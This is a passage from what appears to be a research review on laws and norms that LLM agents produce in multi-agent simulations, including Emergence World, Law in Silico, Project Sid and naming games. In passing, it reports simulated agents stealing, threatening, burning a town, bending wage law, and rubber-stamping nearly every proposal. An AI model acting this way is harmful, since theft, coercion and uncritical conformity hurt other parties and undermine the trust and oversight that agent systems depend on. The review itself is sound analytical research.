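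Ricaud and Galushko offer two interpretations, in tension with each other, of why the constitutions rarely mention humans. In their results, they attribute it to the task, which casts humans as visitors to a world that belongs to AI and leaves them out of the list of things to cover. In their discussion, they treat it as a sign that the models' alignment has room for improvement. But if the task explains the omission, the omission is weak evidence about alignment. A human lawyer who drafted a chess club's rules without mentioning non-members would not be showing indifference to them. A fairer test would use a brief that mentioned humans as neighbours with interests of their own.

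### One of the six models in three games

GPT-OSS-120B, which along with Elephant wrote the most even constitutions, is also the model in Niranjani and colleagues' experiments, so their experiments show what it writes under a very different brief. Besides the public goods game, the researchers ran a grid world, where two teams gather materials for building projects and can attack or rob one another, and a trading game, where each agent swaps goods to reach a private target. The agents wrote their own constitutions in ten runs of each.

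Almost none of the assembly's subject matter reappears. The agents wrote about contributions, penalties and shares. Of the 30 final constitutions, 27 set a minimum contribution or a similar threshold and 29 included a penalty for the authorities to administer. Half had some form of redistribution: three in the grid world, seven in the public goods game and five in trading. None included costly punishment by peers, in which an agent gives up some of its own resources to reduce another's. (In the public goods game an agent can pay one token to take three from another player.)

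The thresholds appear in three different worlds, but this may not reveal a disposition, because Niranjani and colleagues used one template to ask for amendments in all three. The template includes a line reporting the agent's "total contributions". In the trading game, agents cannot contribute, and the Overseer eliminates them for missing their targets. Yet one trading constitution requires every trader to supply "0.5 contribution units per round", a unit that the game does not have. This requirement probably came from the template. When researchers use the same template in different worlds, they may only be measuring its effect on the rules.

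The absence of peer punishment also has several possible explanations. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that a self-governing group is reluctant to impose sanctions on its own members, but that fits poorly with the 29 constitutions that impose penalties on members. The agents avoided rules that cost the punisher something. In the public goods game, the poorest player is eliminated, so paying to punish brings an agent closer to elimination. The ten trading runs add little evidence, because traders have no action for punishing anyone. The same model, GPT-OSS-120B, did write a peer punishment rule in a separate condition, where it repeatedly revised a constitution for a search program that kept high-scoring versions. One version instructs agents to spend a token punishing anyone who contributes less than ten. So the model can readily write such a rule, and whether it does depends on the goal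 of the task.

Two constitutions from the games contain protections similar to the assembly's guaranteed minimum of computing power. A grid-world constitution guarantees every agent 5% of communal resources regardless of penalties, and a public goods constitution sets up an emergency fund for players whose wealth collapses. Agents in the games were not asked for positive rights, as those in the assembly were, but they were asked what explained the eliminations, and a safety net is a natural answer to that question. All six models wrote guarantees of this general kind in the assembly, so if the guarantees reflect a disposition, it is probably not peculiar to GPT-OSS.

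### Laws written to win votes

In both experiments described so far, agents wrote a whole constitution. In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) instead had agents without personas write single laws for specific dilemmas. They took the idea from Nomic, Peter Suber's game in which players change the rules as they go. The four dilemmas all concern AI, and include a self-driving car's collision and a symphony composed by a machine. In each of five rounds, every agent proposes a law, justifies it and votes for one proposal, which may be its own. A winning proposal earns ten points, and if no proposal wins, every agent gets five.

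Hota and Jokinen tested ten open models in two arrangements. In the first, five copies of one model played together, once per dilemma. In the second, all ten models played in one mixed group, six times per dilemma. Models voted for themselves far more often among copies than in the mixed group. Llama 2 did so in 87% of rounds among copies and Qwen3 in 74%, while no model exceeded 44% in the mixed group. Some models were also much better than others at getting laws passed in the mixed group. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 of the 120 rounds, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 won one each, and 30 rounds had no winner.

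The self-voting may result from the scoring rather than from a trait that appears when a model is among copies of itself. A group of five earns ten points when one agent wins, but 25 when all five vote for themselves and nobody wins. Voting for oneself is therefore sensible for copies trying to earn points as a group, just as a minimum contribution is sensible for agents that need wealth. Group size complicates other comparisons. Hota and Jokinen found that the first proposer prevailed in 12% of mixed runs and 25% of same-model runs, which they interpret as a stronger first-mover advantage among copies. But the mixed runs had ten agents and the same-model runs had five, so picking winners at random would give 10% and 20%.

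Hota and Jokinen used two of the competing models, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, to classify proposals and justifications by their main legal theme, but a human coder agreed fairly well with the models' labels for the laws (kappas of 0.76 and 0.72). Justice and fairness was the most common theme, at roughly 40 to 60% in mixed groups and often over 70% of proposals in same-model groups. Legality came second. In mixed groups, arguments about harm made up 30 to 40% of the reasoning on the car collision but under 10% on a discrimination case.

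These themes are broad enough that nearly any drafter would use them, and the published breakdown combines all ten models, so we cannot tell from it whether Qwen3's laws, for example, differ from Llama 2's. Hota and Jokinen also note that they have not yet checked whether agents were making distinct proposals or rewording the same one. Their design has an advantage over the assembly, because an agent without a persona cannot be writing what its character would want. But the points give it a new reason to propose things it does not favour. In a mixed group, laws pass when other models vote for them, so the laws that pass are a poor guide to any single model's values.

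### Laws that grow out of lawsuits

In the last design, laws accumulate from the agents' disputes, and nobody asks the agents to write a constitution or solve a dilemma. *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) places a company and three workers in an isolated town. DeepSeek's chat model plays the company, the workers, the judge and the legislator. The simulation lasts four months, and each agent takes two actions a month. The company can cut wages, demand overtime or spend less on safety, and the workers can negotiate, sue, strike or commit sabotage. The judge may impose a penalty only if an existing law provides for one. At intervals the legislator reviews the lawsuits, especially those that no law covered, and adds, changes or removes rules.

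In the main comparison, the town starts with no laws. The company ignores the first lawsuits, and the workers turn to protests. In the second month the legislator begins closing gaps in the law, and the company then looks for others. Wang and colleagues describe this pattern as a game of cat and mouse. In another version, the town starts with a seed constitution that includes a minimum wage of 30 an hour. At one point the company paid 29.5 to see how the workers would react, then went back to the legal wage after they sued.

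The workers' welfare, a weighted index of cash, pay, hours and safety spending, averaged 67.5 with evolving law and 58.8 with no law. Each setting had six runs, with standard deviations of 7.2 and 11.8. If the standard deviations describe variation between runs, the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p is around 0.16).

The emerging labour code is weak evidence that DeepSeek's model sides with workers, because the legislator's instructions would probably lead it to write labour protections whichever side its model favoured. Wang and colleagues tell the company that its "sole mission" is to maximise capital and tell the workers to maximise their own welfare, and both may break the law if doing so benefits them. They ask the legislator to judge whether existing law sufficiently protects the agents who bring lawsuits. They also give it the town's average wage,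 hours and safety spending, which it could readily use as standards in a statute.

The corrupt version of the town supports this reading. Wang and colleagues gave every ruling or legislative decision that favoured the workers a 70% chance of going the company's way instead. The legislature, running on the same model, then passed laws that helped the company suppress protests. Workers filed 3.7 lawsuits per run, compared with 7 in the honest version, and the company filed 4.3, compared with 0.8.

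Even when the legislator is honest, the personas determine which problems it hears about. When Wang and colleagues told the workers that the courts never help the weak, the workers filed no lawsuits in any run, while the company filed 4.8 on average. A legislator that works from lawsuits would have seen only the company's complaints.

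## Laws and taxes passed in simulated towns

An experiment that predates Wang and colleagues' used personas to influence legislation more directly. Its designers gave three agents firm opinions about a tax, put them in a town with 25 taxpayers, and let the town vote.

### A tax vote in Minecraft

The experiment is part of *Project Sid*, in which researchers at Altera ran societies of agents inside Minecraft. The constitution required every taxpayer to put 20% of its inventory into a community chest. Each run lasted 20 minutes, with five tax seasons in each half, and agents had 20 seconds to pay in each season. The researchers left out police because agents that enforce the law would have been complicated to build.

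The 25 taxpayers, called constituents, could also vote. The published prompts include only one constituent profile, which describes a builder's trade and doesn't mention taxes. The three remaining residents were influencers. In the anti-tax version, an influencer called Thorin had a persona who believed that a 20% tax rate was "incredibly high" and that it should be "around 5-10%". In the pro-tax version, Lira's persona believed the rate should be 25% or more.

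Five minutes into a run, the harness prompted constituents and influencers to say what they thought of the constitution, what should change and what limited them. A separate agent, the election manager, turned their answers into a list of amendments. The constituents voted on each one, and another model call rewrote the constitution to include the amendments that passed. The agents received the new text at ten minutes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, generated the feedback, amendments and votes.

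Before the law changed, constituents paid roughly 20% on average, whichever side the influencers were on. In one anti-tax run, the new law set the rate at 5–10%, and payments fell to 9%. Payments rose in the pro-tax runs. When the researchers froze the constitution, so that agents still gave feedback and voted but the text stayed the same, payments stayed level. So the influencers seem to have affected payments by changing the law rather than through campaigning alone.

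The researchers wrote the 5–10% rate into Thorin's persona before the run began, and the constituents carried it through the feedback, the amendment and the ballot. Constituents running on the same model also voted for higher taxes when the influencers wanted them. Someone who read only one of the two constitutions might conclude that GPT-4o dislikes high taxes or that it favors them, depending on which one they read. Together, the two versions suggest instead that GPT-4o's agents were easy to persuade, at least when the only strong opinions in town were on one side.

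Runs without influencers would have been more informative about the model, but the researchers report none. The closest are runs in which they removed the parts of the agent that handle social awareness, goals and keeping track of the game. In those runs, payments rose after the vote under both kinds of influencer. Perhaps GPT-4o's agents tend towards higher taxes when lobbying cannot affect them. But agents without those parts may just handle their inventories badly, and there were only four runs with each kind of influencer.

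Altera's researchers note that, because their agents run on models trained on existing human knowledge, the simulations cannot show how a society would invent democracy or money from scratch.

### Ten roles and five articles

Akkil and colleagues at the company Emergence AI gave all ten residents of Emergence World strong opinions but planted no lobbyists among them. They ran five towns for 15 days each. In each of the first four towns, all the residents ran on the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth town mixed the four models. All five towns had the same map, tools, starting resources and resident roles.

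Agents in the town constantly lose energy and die if their energy reaches zero. Recharging takes ComputeCredits, the town's currency, and everyone starts with three. To earn more, agents pitch their recent achievements at a landmark called Victory Arch, and the other residents vote on who deserves a grant. Each agent's prompt also includes an Influence score and lists ways to raise it, one of which is getting a proposal accepted at the town hall. An agent therefore has a reason to pass laws whether or not it cares what is in them.

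Each agent's prompt also includes its role description at every turn, and six of the ten descriptions tell the agent to make proposals. Kade, the risk researcher, should "propose controversial laws". Spark, the innovation leader, should aim for the city's highest rate of proposals, collaborations and experiments. Anchor is called the conflict mediator but should stir up productive conflict, partly through town hall proposals. Genome and Horizon should propose new tools or capabilities, and Flora, the resource strategist, should propose changes to how credits move.

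The towns also began with a seed constitution of five articles:

1. *Non-finality.* Agents may amend the constitution through town hall proposals, which pass when at least 70% of all agents vote in favour.
2. *Civic participation.* Every agent must take part in the public billboard, the proposals and the grant votes, and must exercise independent judgement.
3. *Equality through contribution.* Equality is a status that agents keep by contributing. Stagnation is a breach of the social contract, and nobody has to recognise a claim of discovery or progress without a verifiable artifact or a repeatable demonstration.
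4. *Mutable identity.* Agents may rename, copy or redefine themselves, but they remain responsible for what they did before.
5. *ComputeCredit economy.* Credits reward contribution and impact, and a grant pitch must link to evidence.

Under the third article of the towns' starting document, agents that fail to produce tangible results towards their goals already lose "the right to influence the city's resource allocation". The second and third articles conflict on silence, which one treats as a violation of civic duty and the other permits. Any town that started with this document was likely to pass laws about idleness and proof, whatever model it ran on.

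### The inaction tax

On the first simulated day, the agents in the Claude town passed twelve measures. Flora proposed one of them, titled "Inaction Tax: Redistributing Credits from Stagnant Agents". Six other agents voted for it, and it appears in the log as implemented.

A town of Claude agents could pass any law it liked, and one of the first things it did was tax idle agents. Almost every word of the tax's title was already in the text that Akkil and colleagues had written for the agents, so the tax is less clear evidence of the agents' values than it looks on its own.

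| In the title | In the brief |
|---|---|
| Inaction | Flora's role: the economy should "punish inaction" |
| Tax | Flora's role: proposals for "taxes, bounties, penalties, redistribution" |
| Redistributing | the last item on the same list |
| Credits | Flora's role: proposals that "reshape how credits move" |
| Stagnant | Flora's role: track who is stagnating; third article: stagnation is a breach |

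Flora's role ends with a "north star", or overriding goal, of an economy in which doing nothing is expensive. An inaction tax is about the most direct way to create one.

Akkil and colleagues do not make this connection. They describe the first day's laws as spontaneous, and they published the law's title and the role description in separate appendices. The connection is an inference from the wording, and only an experiment that changed the wording could confirm it. The inference is still strong, because Flora received the role description at every turn. The link to the seed constitution is weaker. The prompt tells agents that they can find more in the constitution at the town hall, but Flora may not have read the third article before drafting the tax.

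Flora's proposal is very weak evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.6 favours taxing the idle, because two premises of the argument from a rule to a model's values do not hold for it. Nobody ordered Flora to propose the tax, but the brief supplied a goal that the tax obviously serves, and the tax is also exactly what the persona would want. The proposal may show that the model has no strong aversion to such a tax, since the agent could have ignored that part of the role or proposed a milder measure.

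Akkil and colleagues quote only the law's title, but its details would be more revealing. Flora's role left the drafter to decide how high the tax should be, how long an agent must be idle before paying, whether a sick or penniless agent is exempt, and who receives the money, just as the lawyer's role left open the notice period in the lease. The paper also doesn't report whether any agent ever paid the tax. Its log marks a measure as implemented once the town hall's administrator, an invisible software agent, has processed it, whether or not the measure has any effect. In the mixed town, the log marked a proposal to create a new resident as implemented, but the resident never appeared.

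The six agents who voted for the tax had other roles, most of which do not mention taxes. Their support could come from the shared parts of the brief, which warn every agent that empty talk and passive observation have negative consequences. It could also come from a habit of approving proposals, since the Claude town's agents approved nearly everything. On the first day, no agent had had time to stagnate, so none of the voters had much reason to expect to pay the tax.

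Another Flora, in the Grok town, had the same role description but ran on a different model. About an hour after the first fight on the first day, this Flora threatened Anchor with the words "Stagnant pitches cost us all—tax evaders pay first", and five minutes later stole Anchor's credits. The Grok town never added a tax, or any other article, to its constitution. Both Floras took up stagnation and taxes, which makes the role description an even likelier source of the theme. But the other Flora wrote a law, while this one stole. One incident from each town is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the theme came from the role description and the model influenced how each Flora acted on it.

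The Gemini town would make a better test, because its residents all survived and passed laws. If its Flora also proposed an inaction tax, that would be nearly conclusive evidence that the role description led to the Claude town's law. A different proposal, such as a guaranteed income, would suggest that the model contributed more. Akkil and colleagues do not list the Gemini town's articles in their paper. The proposal and vote records would show what Flora proposed, but in mid-2026 the project's public repository still listed the full record of tool calls as coming soon.

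### Falsifiability, wagers and trust scores

Akkil and colleagues report that the Claude town also passed laws on falsifiability and wagers. Both subjects closely match parts of the brief, though less completely than the inaction tax does.

Anchor proposed the "Falsifiability Standard: All Public Research Claims Must Be Testable" on the first day. The law more likely came from the third article of the seed constitution, which requires verifiable artifacts and repeatable demonstrations, than from Anchor's role as conflict mediator, which explains why Anchor would want to challenge other agents but doesn't mention research. A law about research claims is also unsurprising because the prompt calls scientific exploration "the richest calling in Emergence World", and the roles of Genome and Mira both involve experiments with hypotheses.

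However, the law differs slightly from its probable source. The third article requires proof that a claim is true, whereas Anchor's standard requires that a claim could turn out to be false. The second idea is the philosopher Karl Popper's test for what counts as science. The published prompts do not contain the word "falsifiability", so Claude most likely learned the idea from its training text. That makes the law part instruction and part recalled philosophy, and the model's values explain almost none of it. Claude might still have a persistent preference for falsifiability over proof, but one title is not enough evidence to show it.

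The articles on wager accountability seem connected to Kade, the risk researcher, whose role is to wager resources on uncertain outcomes, bet publicly on predictions, challenge others to high-stakes wagers, and publish every result, including the failures. Residents of a town with such an agent would probably want rules about bets. But Akkil and colleagues do not name the proposer or give the wording, so the shared subject is the only evidence of a connection. If Kade wrote the articles, they probably came from the role, but if the victims of Kade's wagers wrote them, they were a response to events in the town and the role was only an indirect cause.

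Anvil's "Agent Reputation Protocol: Earned Trust Scores" is the hardest of the first day's laws to trace. Anvil is the capability architect, whose job is to find what is missing in the world and design a solution, and nothing in that role concerns reputation. The prompt does show every agent a trust level for each of its own relationships, so Anvil already had an example of trust being recorded. But the brief did not ask for these private levels to become a public score. Measures like this one are a good place to start looking for Claude's own contribution to the town's laws. The next step is to test whether agents propose trust scores again in a town where the prompt does not display trust.

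Because the brief is long and covers money, science, conflict, culture and risk, a determined reader can trace almost any law to some part of it. The match between Flora's role and the inaction tax is persuasive because it is so dense, with one title drawing on one short paragraph. The match for trust scores is weaker and might be a coincidence. To guard against spurious matches, researchers could ask people who do not know who proposed each law to match the laws to the ten role descriptions. If they matched the tax to Flora's role much more often than the one time in ten expected from guessing, the evidence for the role's influence would no longer depend on a single reader's judgement.

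### The same brief and very different amounts of law

If the brief explained everything, the towns should have legislated about equally, and they did not.

| Town | Alive after 15 days | Articles added | Buildings in common use | Tools in common use | Public posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 32 | 88.2% | 72.6% | 249 |
| Mixed | 3 | 15 | 100% | 82.1% | 360 |
| Gemini | 10 | 12 | 94.1% | 76.9% | 281 |
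| Grok | 0 | 0 | 64.7% | 56.4% | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 23.5% | 21.4% | 12 |

"Common use" means that at least three of the ten agents visited the building or used the tool.

The cleanest comparison in the study is between Claude and Gemini, because both towns kept all ten residents for the full 15 days. Gemini's agents were slightly more active by the other measures in the table, with more buildings, tools and public writing, but they added 12 articles to their constitution while Claude's added 32. General activity therefore doesn't explain the gap, which comes from some difference between the models.

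The zeros are harder to interpret because the Grok town lost all its residents within four days and the GPT-5-mini town within seven. Early extinction explains part of the zeros, but probably not all of them. At the Gemini town's average pace of 0.8 articles a day, Grok's agents would have added about three articles in four days and GPT-5-mini's between five and six in seven. If articles arrived independently at that pace, the chance of adding none would be $e^{-3.2} \approx 0.04$ for Grok and $e^{-5.6} \approx 0.004$ for GPT-5-mini. The calculation is rough, because the Gemini town may have added most of its articles in the second week, and Akkil and colleagues do not give the dates. Still, four days without an article is a long time compared with the Claude town's first day.

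The two failures also look different. Grok's agents made a few proposals and cast most of their votes in favour, so they were willing to use the town hall, even though nothing reached the constitution. GPT-5-mini's agents also made proposals, but nobody voted on them. They barely explored the town, declared almost no relationships and did too little to stay alive. The model failed to find its way around the 120 tools, so its lack of laws is poor evidence of any attitude to law.

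So the model affected at least the number of laws passed. A large number might reflect a liking for formal rules. It might equally reflect diligence, because under the brief participation is a duty, accepted proposals earn Influence, and six agents are instructed to propose things. Either trait could be a stable feature of Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only the liking for rules would be a normative disposition of the kind in question. Simulating a town whose brief never mentioned proposals, and where passing one earned nothing, would help to separate the two.

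A count of articles also leaves out what the articles require, so two towns with similar counts could have opposite constitutions. The topic profiles of Ricaud and Galushko's assemblies have the same limitation. Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that a high count can mean overregulation.

### Ninety-eight per cent in favour

Claude's agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour. Akkil and colleagues treat 55–85% as a healthy range and anything higher as a rubber stamp. In the paper, they add that so many votes suggest active engagement. On the company's website, they say more bluntly that meaningful dissent was "largely absent".

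How the town counts votes affects this figure. With ten living residents, the 70% threshold is seven votes. The proposer's vote counts automatically, so a measure needs six more, and it passes on the sixth without waiting for anyone else. The 58 proposals drew 332 votes, an average of 5.7 each, which is about what one would expect if most passed on the sixth vote and a few stalled earlier. If the 332 votes exclude the proposers' automatic ones, about 325 were in favour, enough to pass at most 54 of the 58 proposals.

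When a measure passes this way, up to three residents have not voted. Even if all three oppose it, the record will show six votes to none if the supporters reach the town hall first. Flora's role includes lobbying agents face to face before votes, which would tend to bring supporters in early. An agent with doubts may also spend its turn on something other than voting.

Early closing does not hide opposition completely, however. Suppose three of the nine other residents opposed every proposal and everyone voted in random order. On average, 2.6 of the three would vote before the sixth supporter did, and the recorded approval would be about 70%. The actual figure was 98%, so open opposition was rare among the agents that voted, but the others may have agreed, disagreed or never looked at the proposal. Letting every vote run for a full day, and recording an abstention for anyone who stayed away,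 would answer that with almost no extra effort.

Claude's agents voted for nearly everything, even though the prompt tells every agent to weigh the pros and cons of proposals and not to "simply vote 'for' everything". The seed constitution also requires agents to express themselves but not to conform. Because the instructions discouraged this, the high approval is better evidence about the model than the inaction tax is. It also resembles the agreeableness that Park and colleagues noticed in Smallville. Gemini's agents, with the same instructions and counting rule, stayed within the 55–85% range, so copies of one model do not automatically agree with each other.

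Claude's agents may also have approved proposals for other reasons. Agents gain Influence when their proposals pass, so they have a reason to propose things that others will accept, and Claude's agents may have been good at guessing what those were. Many of the proposals may also have been easy to accept because they extended principles already in the constitution. For example, an agent that already believes in verifiable proof has little reason to vote against a proposal for testable claims.

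If the agreeableness is real, it weakens the other evidence from the Claude town. When an agent votes yes on nearly everything, we learn little from its vote for a particular law. The six votes for Flora's tax, for example, may have been cast only because Flora asked. Approval was more informative in the shared-resource games described earlier, where agents often voted no.

### One published run per town

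Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times but report one representative run of each. They say each town's general character was the same every time but the specific numbers varied, and they don't say by how much. The size of that variation matters more for laws than for survival, because "everyone died" is easy to recognise across runs, while 32 articles could have been 20 or 45. Laws within a town also build on each other. A productive first day gives the agents more institutions to amend, so a small accident early on could lead to a large difference by the end. Publishing the article counts from the unreported runs would be the simplest way to check how reliable the gap between Claude and Gemini is.

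Akkil and colleagues used cheaper models rather than each developer's best because running ten agents for 15 days is expensive. They describe the four models as matched by cost tier, but the match is loose. Sonnet is Anthropic's middle tier, above the smaller Haiku, while "Flash" and "mini" are Google's and OpenAI's labels for lighter models. The version of Grok they used answers without a reasoning stage. The Claude town may have passed more laws partly because its residents were the most capable. Akkil and colleagues say their results do not rank the models or support causal claims about them.

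Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the subject. It markets verified and governed AI agents, and it ends its web page about the experiment by arguing that future autonomous systems need "formally verified safety architectures". Results in which unconstrained agents burn down their town support that argument. The commercial interest gives less reason to doubt the results about legislation, because a company selling restraints gains little from agents that calmly pass 32 articles. The company also published the role descriptions, which outsiders can use to question its description of the laws as spontaneous.

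The web page and the paper give different impressions of voting in the mixed town. The web page places the town's approval rate within the healthy range and reports that the town showed the strongest evidence of substantive debate. The paper places the rate near the 55% threshold for gridlock and describes a population that did not converge on shared priorities. Both accounts could be accurate if the rate was just above 55%.

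### Rulers in the press, residents in the paper

Several press accounts described the models as rulers of the towns rather than residents. Fortune (2026) described each simulation as "governed by a different AI". Riethmüller, in *Research simulation*, an article for the German technology site heise, likened the experiment to the city-building game SimCity and wrote that each model controlled a city of ten agents and could also build libraries, town halls and police stations. In the paper, each resident is a separate agent with its own role and memory, and no model rules over the town. The town hall, library and police station are there from the start.

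In the experiment, a character instructed to push for taxes proposed the inaction tax, and six neighbours approved it. Describing Claude as the town's single ruler would make the tax look like Claude's own policy, which would mislead anyone trying to read values from the town's laws.

Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), a magazine feature from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, opens by describing the result as chaos in all five worlds. That is wrong about the Claude town, which kept all its residents and had no recorded violent crime, theft or arson. Yetman's *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (2026) correctly describes the basic set-up, in which the agents are residents and vote at the town hall, but it includes little about the laws or the role descriptions. Its statement that the agents received the same starting prompts in every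 world is true but slightly misleading, because a reader could easily assume that identical prompts are neutral.

Yetman, writing on 21 November 2026, still described only the first set of towns. Emergence AI has announced a second season in its repository, with larger models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT 5.4) and another mixed town. The company appears to have published no results from it by early December, and no independent group seems to have repeated the first season. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a follow-up from November, introduces a new simulated world for studying how agents enforce shared rules. The second season should help show whether Claude's lead in legislation depends on the model version. But if Flora has the same role in that season, another inaction tax will be no more informative about the model than the first.

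## Norms that form through interaction and selection

Every law in Emergence World had a proposer, so a reader could look for its source in the proposer's role description. Unwritten norms instead build up over many encounters between agents, without a proposer. In some experiments the software also discards the lowest-scoring agents or rules, which can leave a group with a rule that few of its members would have written.

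### Three tests for a norm

Anagnou and Salge define a norm as a regularity in a community's behaviour that members maintain by affecting things other members have a stake in. A similar community could have ended up with a different norm. The definition assumes nothing about the members' psychology, and each part of it comes with a test.

The regularity test asks whether behaviour in the group has become more alike. Animals in a dry landscape that all drink at one water source pass it easily. They fail the removal test, in which a researcher takes away the members' means of rewarding or penalising one another and checks whether the regularity disappears. The animals would go on drinking there, because the landscape explains the habit and the other animals don't. (A habit that outlives its enforcement still counts as a norm if the same community once enforced it.)

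In the rerun test, a researcher starts the system many times under similar conditions and checks whether it settles on different regularities. High-speed trading fails this test. A dedicated fibre-optic cable cut the round trip for a message between Chicago and New York from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. Firms would pay for such speed only if they had rivals, so the pressure is social. But every market of this design ends up in the same race, because the first firm to invest in speed would undo any slower arrangement. Sharecropping passes the test. In survey data from over 300 Indian villages, almost everyone within a village divided the harvest on the same terms, but the terms varied between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

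The more clearly the rerun test shows that a rule is a norm, the less the rule seems to reveal about the model's values. Inferring a value from a rule requires the rule to recur across reruns, but a rule counts as a norm only if it could have turned out differently.

There is no contradiction here, since a norm belongs to a community and a disposition belongs to a model. But researchers need to consider comparisons between runs of the same model together with comparisons between models.

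| Runs of one model | Other models in the same game | Likeliest source of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| differ | also differ from run to run | the history of each run |
| agree | settle on the same rule | the game, or training that the models share |
| agree | settle on other rules | the model, perhaps through a trained bias |

### The naming game

The simplest experiment of this type is about names. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, created populations of 24 agents running on one model and repeatedly paired them at random. Each agent in a pair picks one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. The prompt shows each agent its last five encounters and tells it to maximise its own points, but doesn't mention a population.

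An agent that matches its partner with probability $p$ earns an average of $150p - 50$ points per encounter. Picking at random among ten letters gives $p = 0.1$ and an average loss of 35 points, so agents have good reason to coordinate. Populations running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on three versions of Meta's Llama each converged on a single letter, most within 15 rounds.

The payoffs explain why a convention appeared, but they favour no particular letter. The winning letter varied from run to run, but some letters won much more often than others, and these favourites differed between models. Initial preferences do not appear to explain the favourites for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2, since Ashery and colleagues found no significant preference among the ten letters on an agent's first move in either model.

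They traced the bias in a smaller game with only two letters, Q and M. On its first move, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically even. After a match it nearly always kept its letter, and after a mismatch it nearly always switched. The bias appeared on the third move. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed both times, chose M with probability 0.848. An agent that had played Q and then M, and also failed both times, chose Q with probability only 0.451. An unbiased agent would return to its first letter with the same probability in both cases. Agents therefore begin to encounter M slightly more often, each match on M reinforces it, and the population shifts toward M.

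So the bias is in how the model reacts to a history. Asking an agent with no history which letter it prefers would not reveal the bias, though most people test a model's preferences in roughly this way.

Ashery and colleagues also measured how firmly a population held a convention by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Nobody seems to have tried this on written laws, but it would be a good way to find out whether agents merely tolerate a rule or return to it under pressure.

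Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that such results cannot be distinguished from a model's memory of published naming games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that the strength and direction of the collective bias vary between models, which memory alone does not easily explain. Both sides may be partly right, because a model could have learned from the literature that players in this game converge, but would have found no obvious reason there to converge on M.

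Anagnou and Salge count the convention as a norm, though only weakly by the rerun test because of the skew towards certain letters. They infer that agents maintain it from the fact that agents can affect each other's scores, but they do not cite a run without scores. The points are a context-level stake supplied by the experimenter, so the game shows that agents can sustain a norm when they have a reason to, but provides little evidence about which norms they would form without one.

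### Larger groups

Population size matters a great deal. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., PNAS, August 2026) used the same payoffs and five-encounter memory but let agents choose between only two words. The experiments used four models and eleven word pairs, many of them socially loaded.

Calling a language model for every move of ten thousand agents would cost too much, so they extracted each model's behaviour in advance. A two-word encounter has four possible outcomes, and an agent remembers at most five encounters, so the number of possible memories is

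$$1 + 4 + 4^2 + 4^3 + 4^4 + 4^5 = 1365.$$

For each memory, the researchers recorded in a table the probability that the model picks each word. Simulated agents then sampled their moves from this table, and the results closely matched those of populations running on the live models.

When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", for example, 63% of runs ended on "African" in the smallest of four population sizes. That share rose to 72%, 98% and 100% as the population grew. Every model and word pair had a threshold size, from two agents to about ten thousand, beyond which all populations that reached consensus chose the same word. A few large Llama populations never reached consensus. Beyond the threshold, the convention fails the rerun test, so Anagnou and Salge no longer count it as a norm.

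This happens mostly because of averaging. In a small group, a few lucky matches can fill everyone's memory with one word before the model's slight bias has any effect. In a large group, the lucky streaks cancel out, and the bias determines which word the group adopts. Adding voters had a similar effect on the three-question ballot described earlier, where a large assembly of copies almost always passed a measure that each copy usually rejected.

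A result that comes out the same every time can reflect something about the model, but it doesn't always match what an individual agent prefers. On their own, agents from all four models were about equally neutral between "her" and "his", yet Qwen and Phi populations converged on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations converged on "his". The game was identical, so the difference must come from the models. However, a fresh Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", while populations of six or more Llama agents lean towards "gay", so inferring Llama's preference from the population would get it backwards.

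Only the table of 1,365 probabilities is a property of the model. The group's convention follows from that table and the number of agents, which the experimenter chose. Even the table records how a model plays a matching game rather than what it values. City St George's, the London university where two of the researchers work, makes the same point in its summary, saying that the bias is a mismatch between individual and group and doesn't measure a departure from human values.

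A larger group does not always give a model's own bias more influence. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that in groups of 20 to 500 agents, the majority's influence held steady or grew with group size, while the influence of the built-in bias tended to shrink. An early lead probably matters more as such groups get larger. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), which reuses the extracted tables, reports that it also matters which agents interact with each other. A researcher who finds that ten agents always adopt the same rule should at least try thirty before attributing the rule to the model.

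### Giving and keeping

Unlike agents choosing a letter, donors in the donor game give up something they could keep. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) gave twelve copies of one model 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, the software paired the agents and made one of each pair the donor. The recipient got twice what the donor gave up. No two agents met twice, so a donor could not expect repayment from the same partner. The donor saw how much the recipient had given in the previous round, how much that recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps.

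If every donor gave everything, the average agent would finish with 30,720 units. But each agent does better in the short run by keeping its units, and the prompt sets the goal of finishing with as many as possible.

Before playing, each agent writes a one-sentence strategy. The richer half survive to the next generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own. Over ten generations, average wealth rose in societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell in societies of GPT-4o. One tenth-generation Claude strategy opens with a donation of 62%, while a GPT-4o strategy from the same generation opens with 6%. Both trends persisted when the multiplier was 1.5 or 3 instead of 2.

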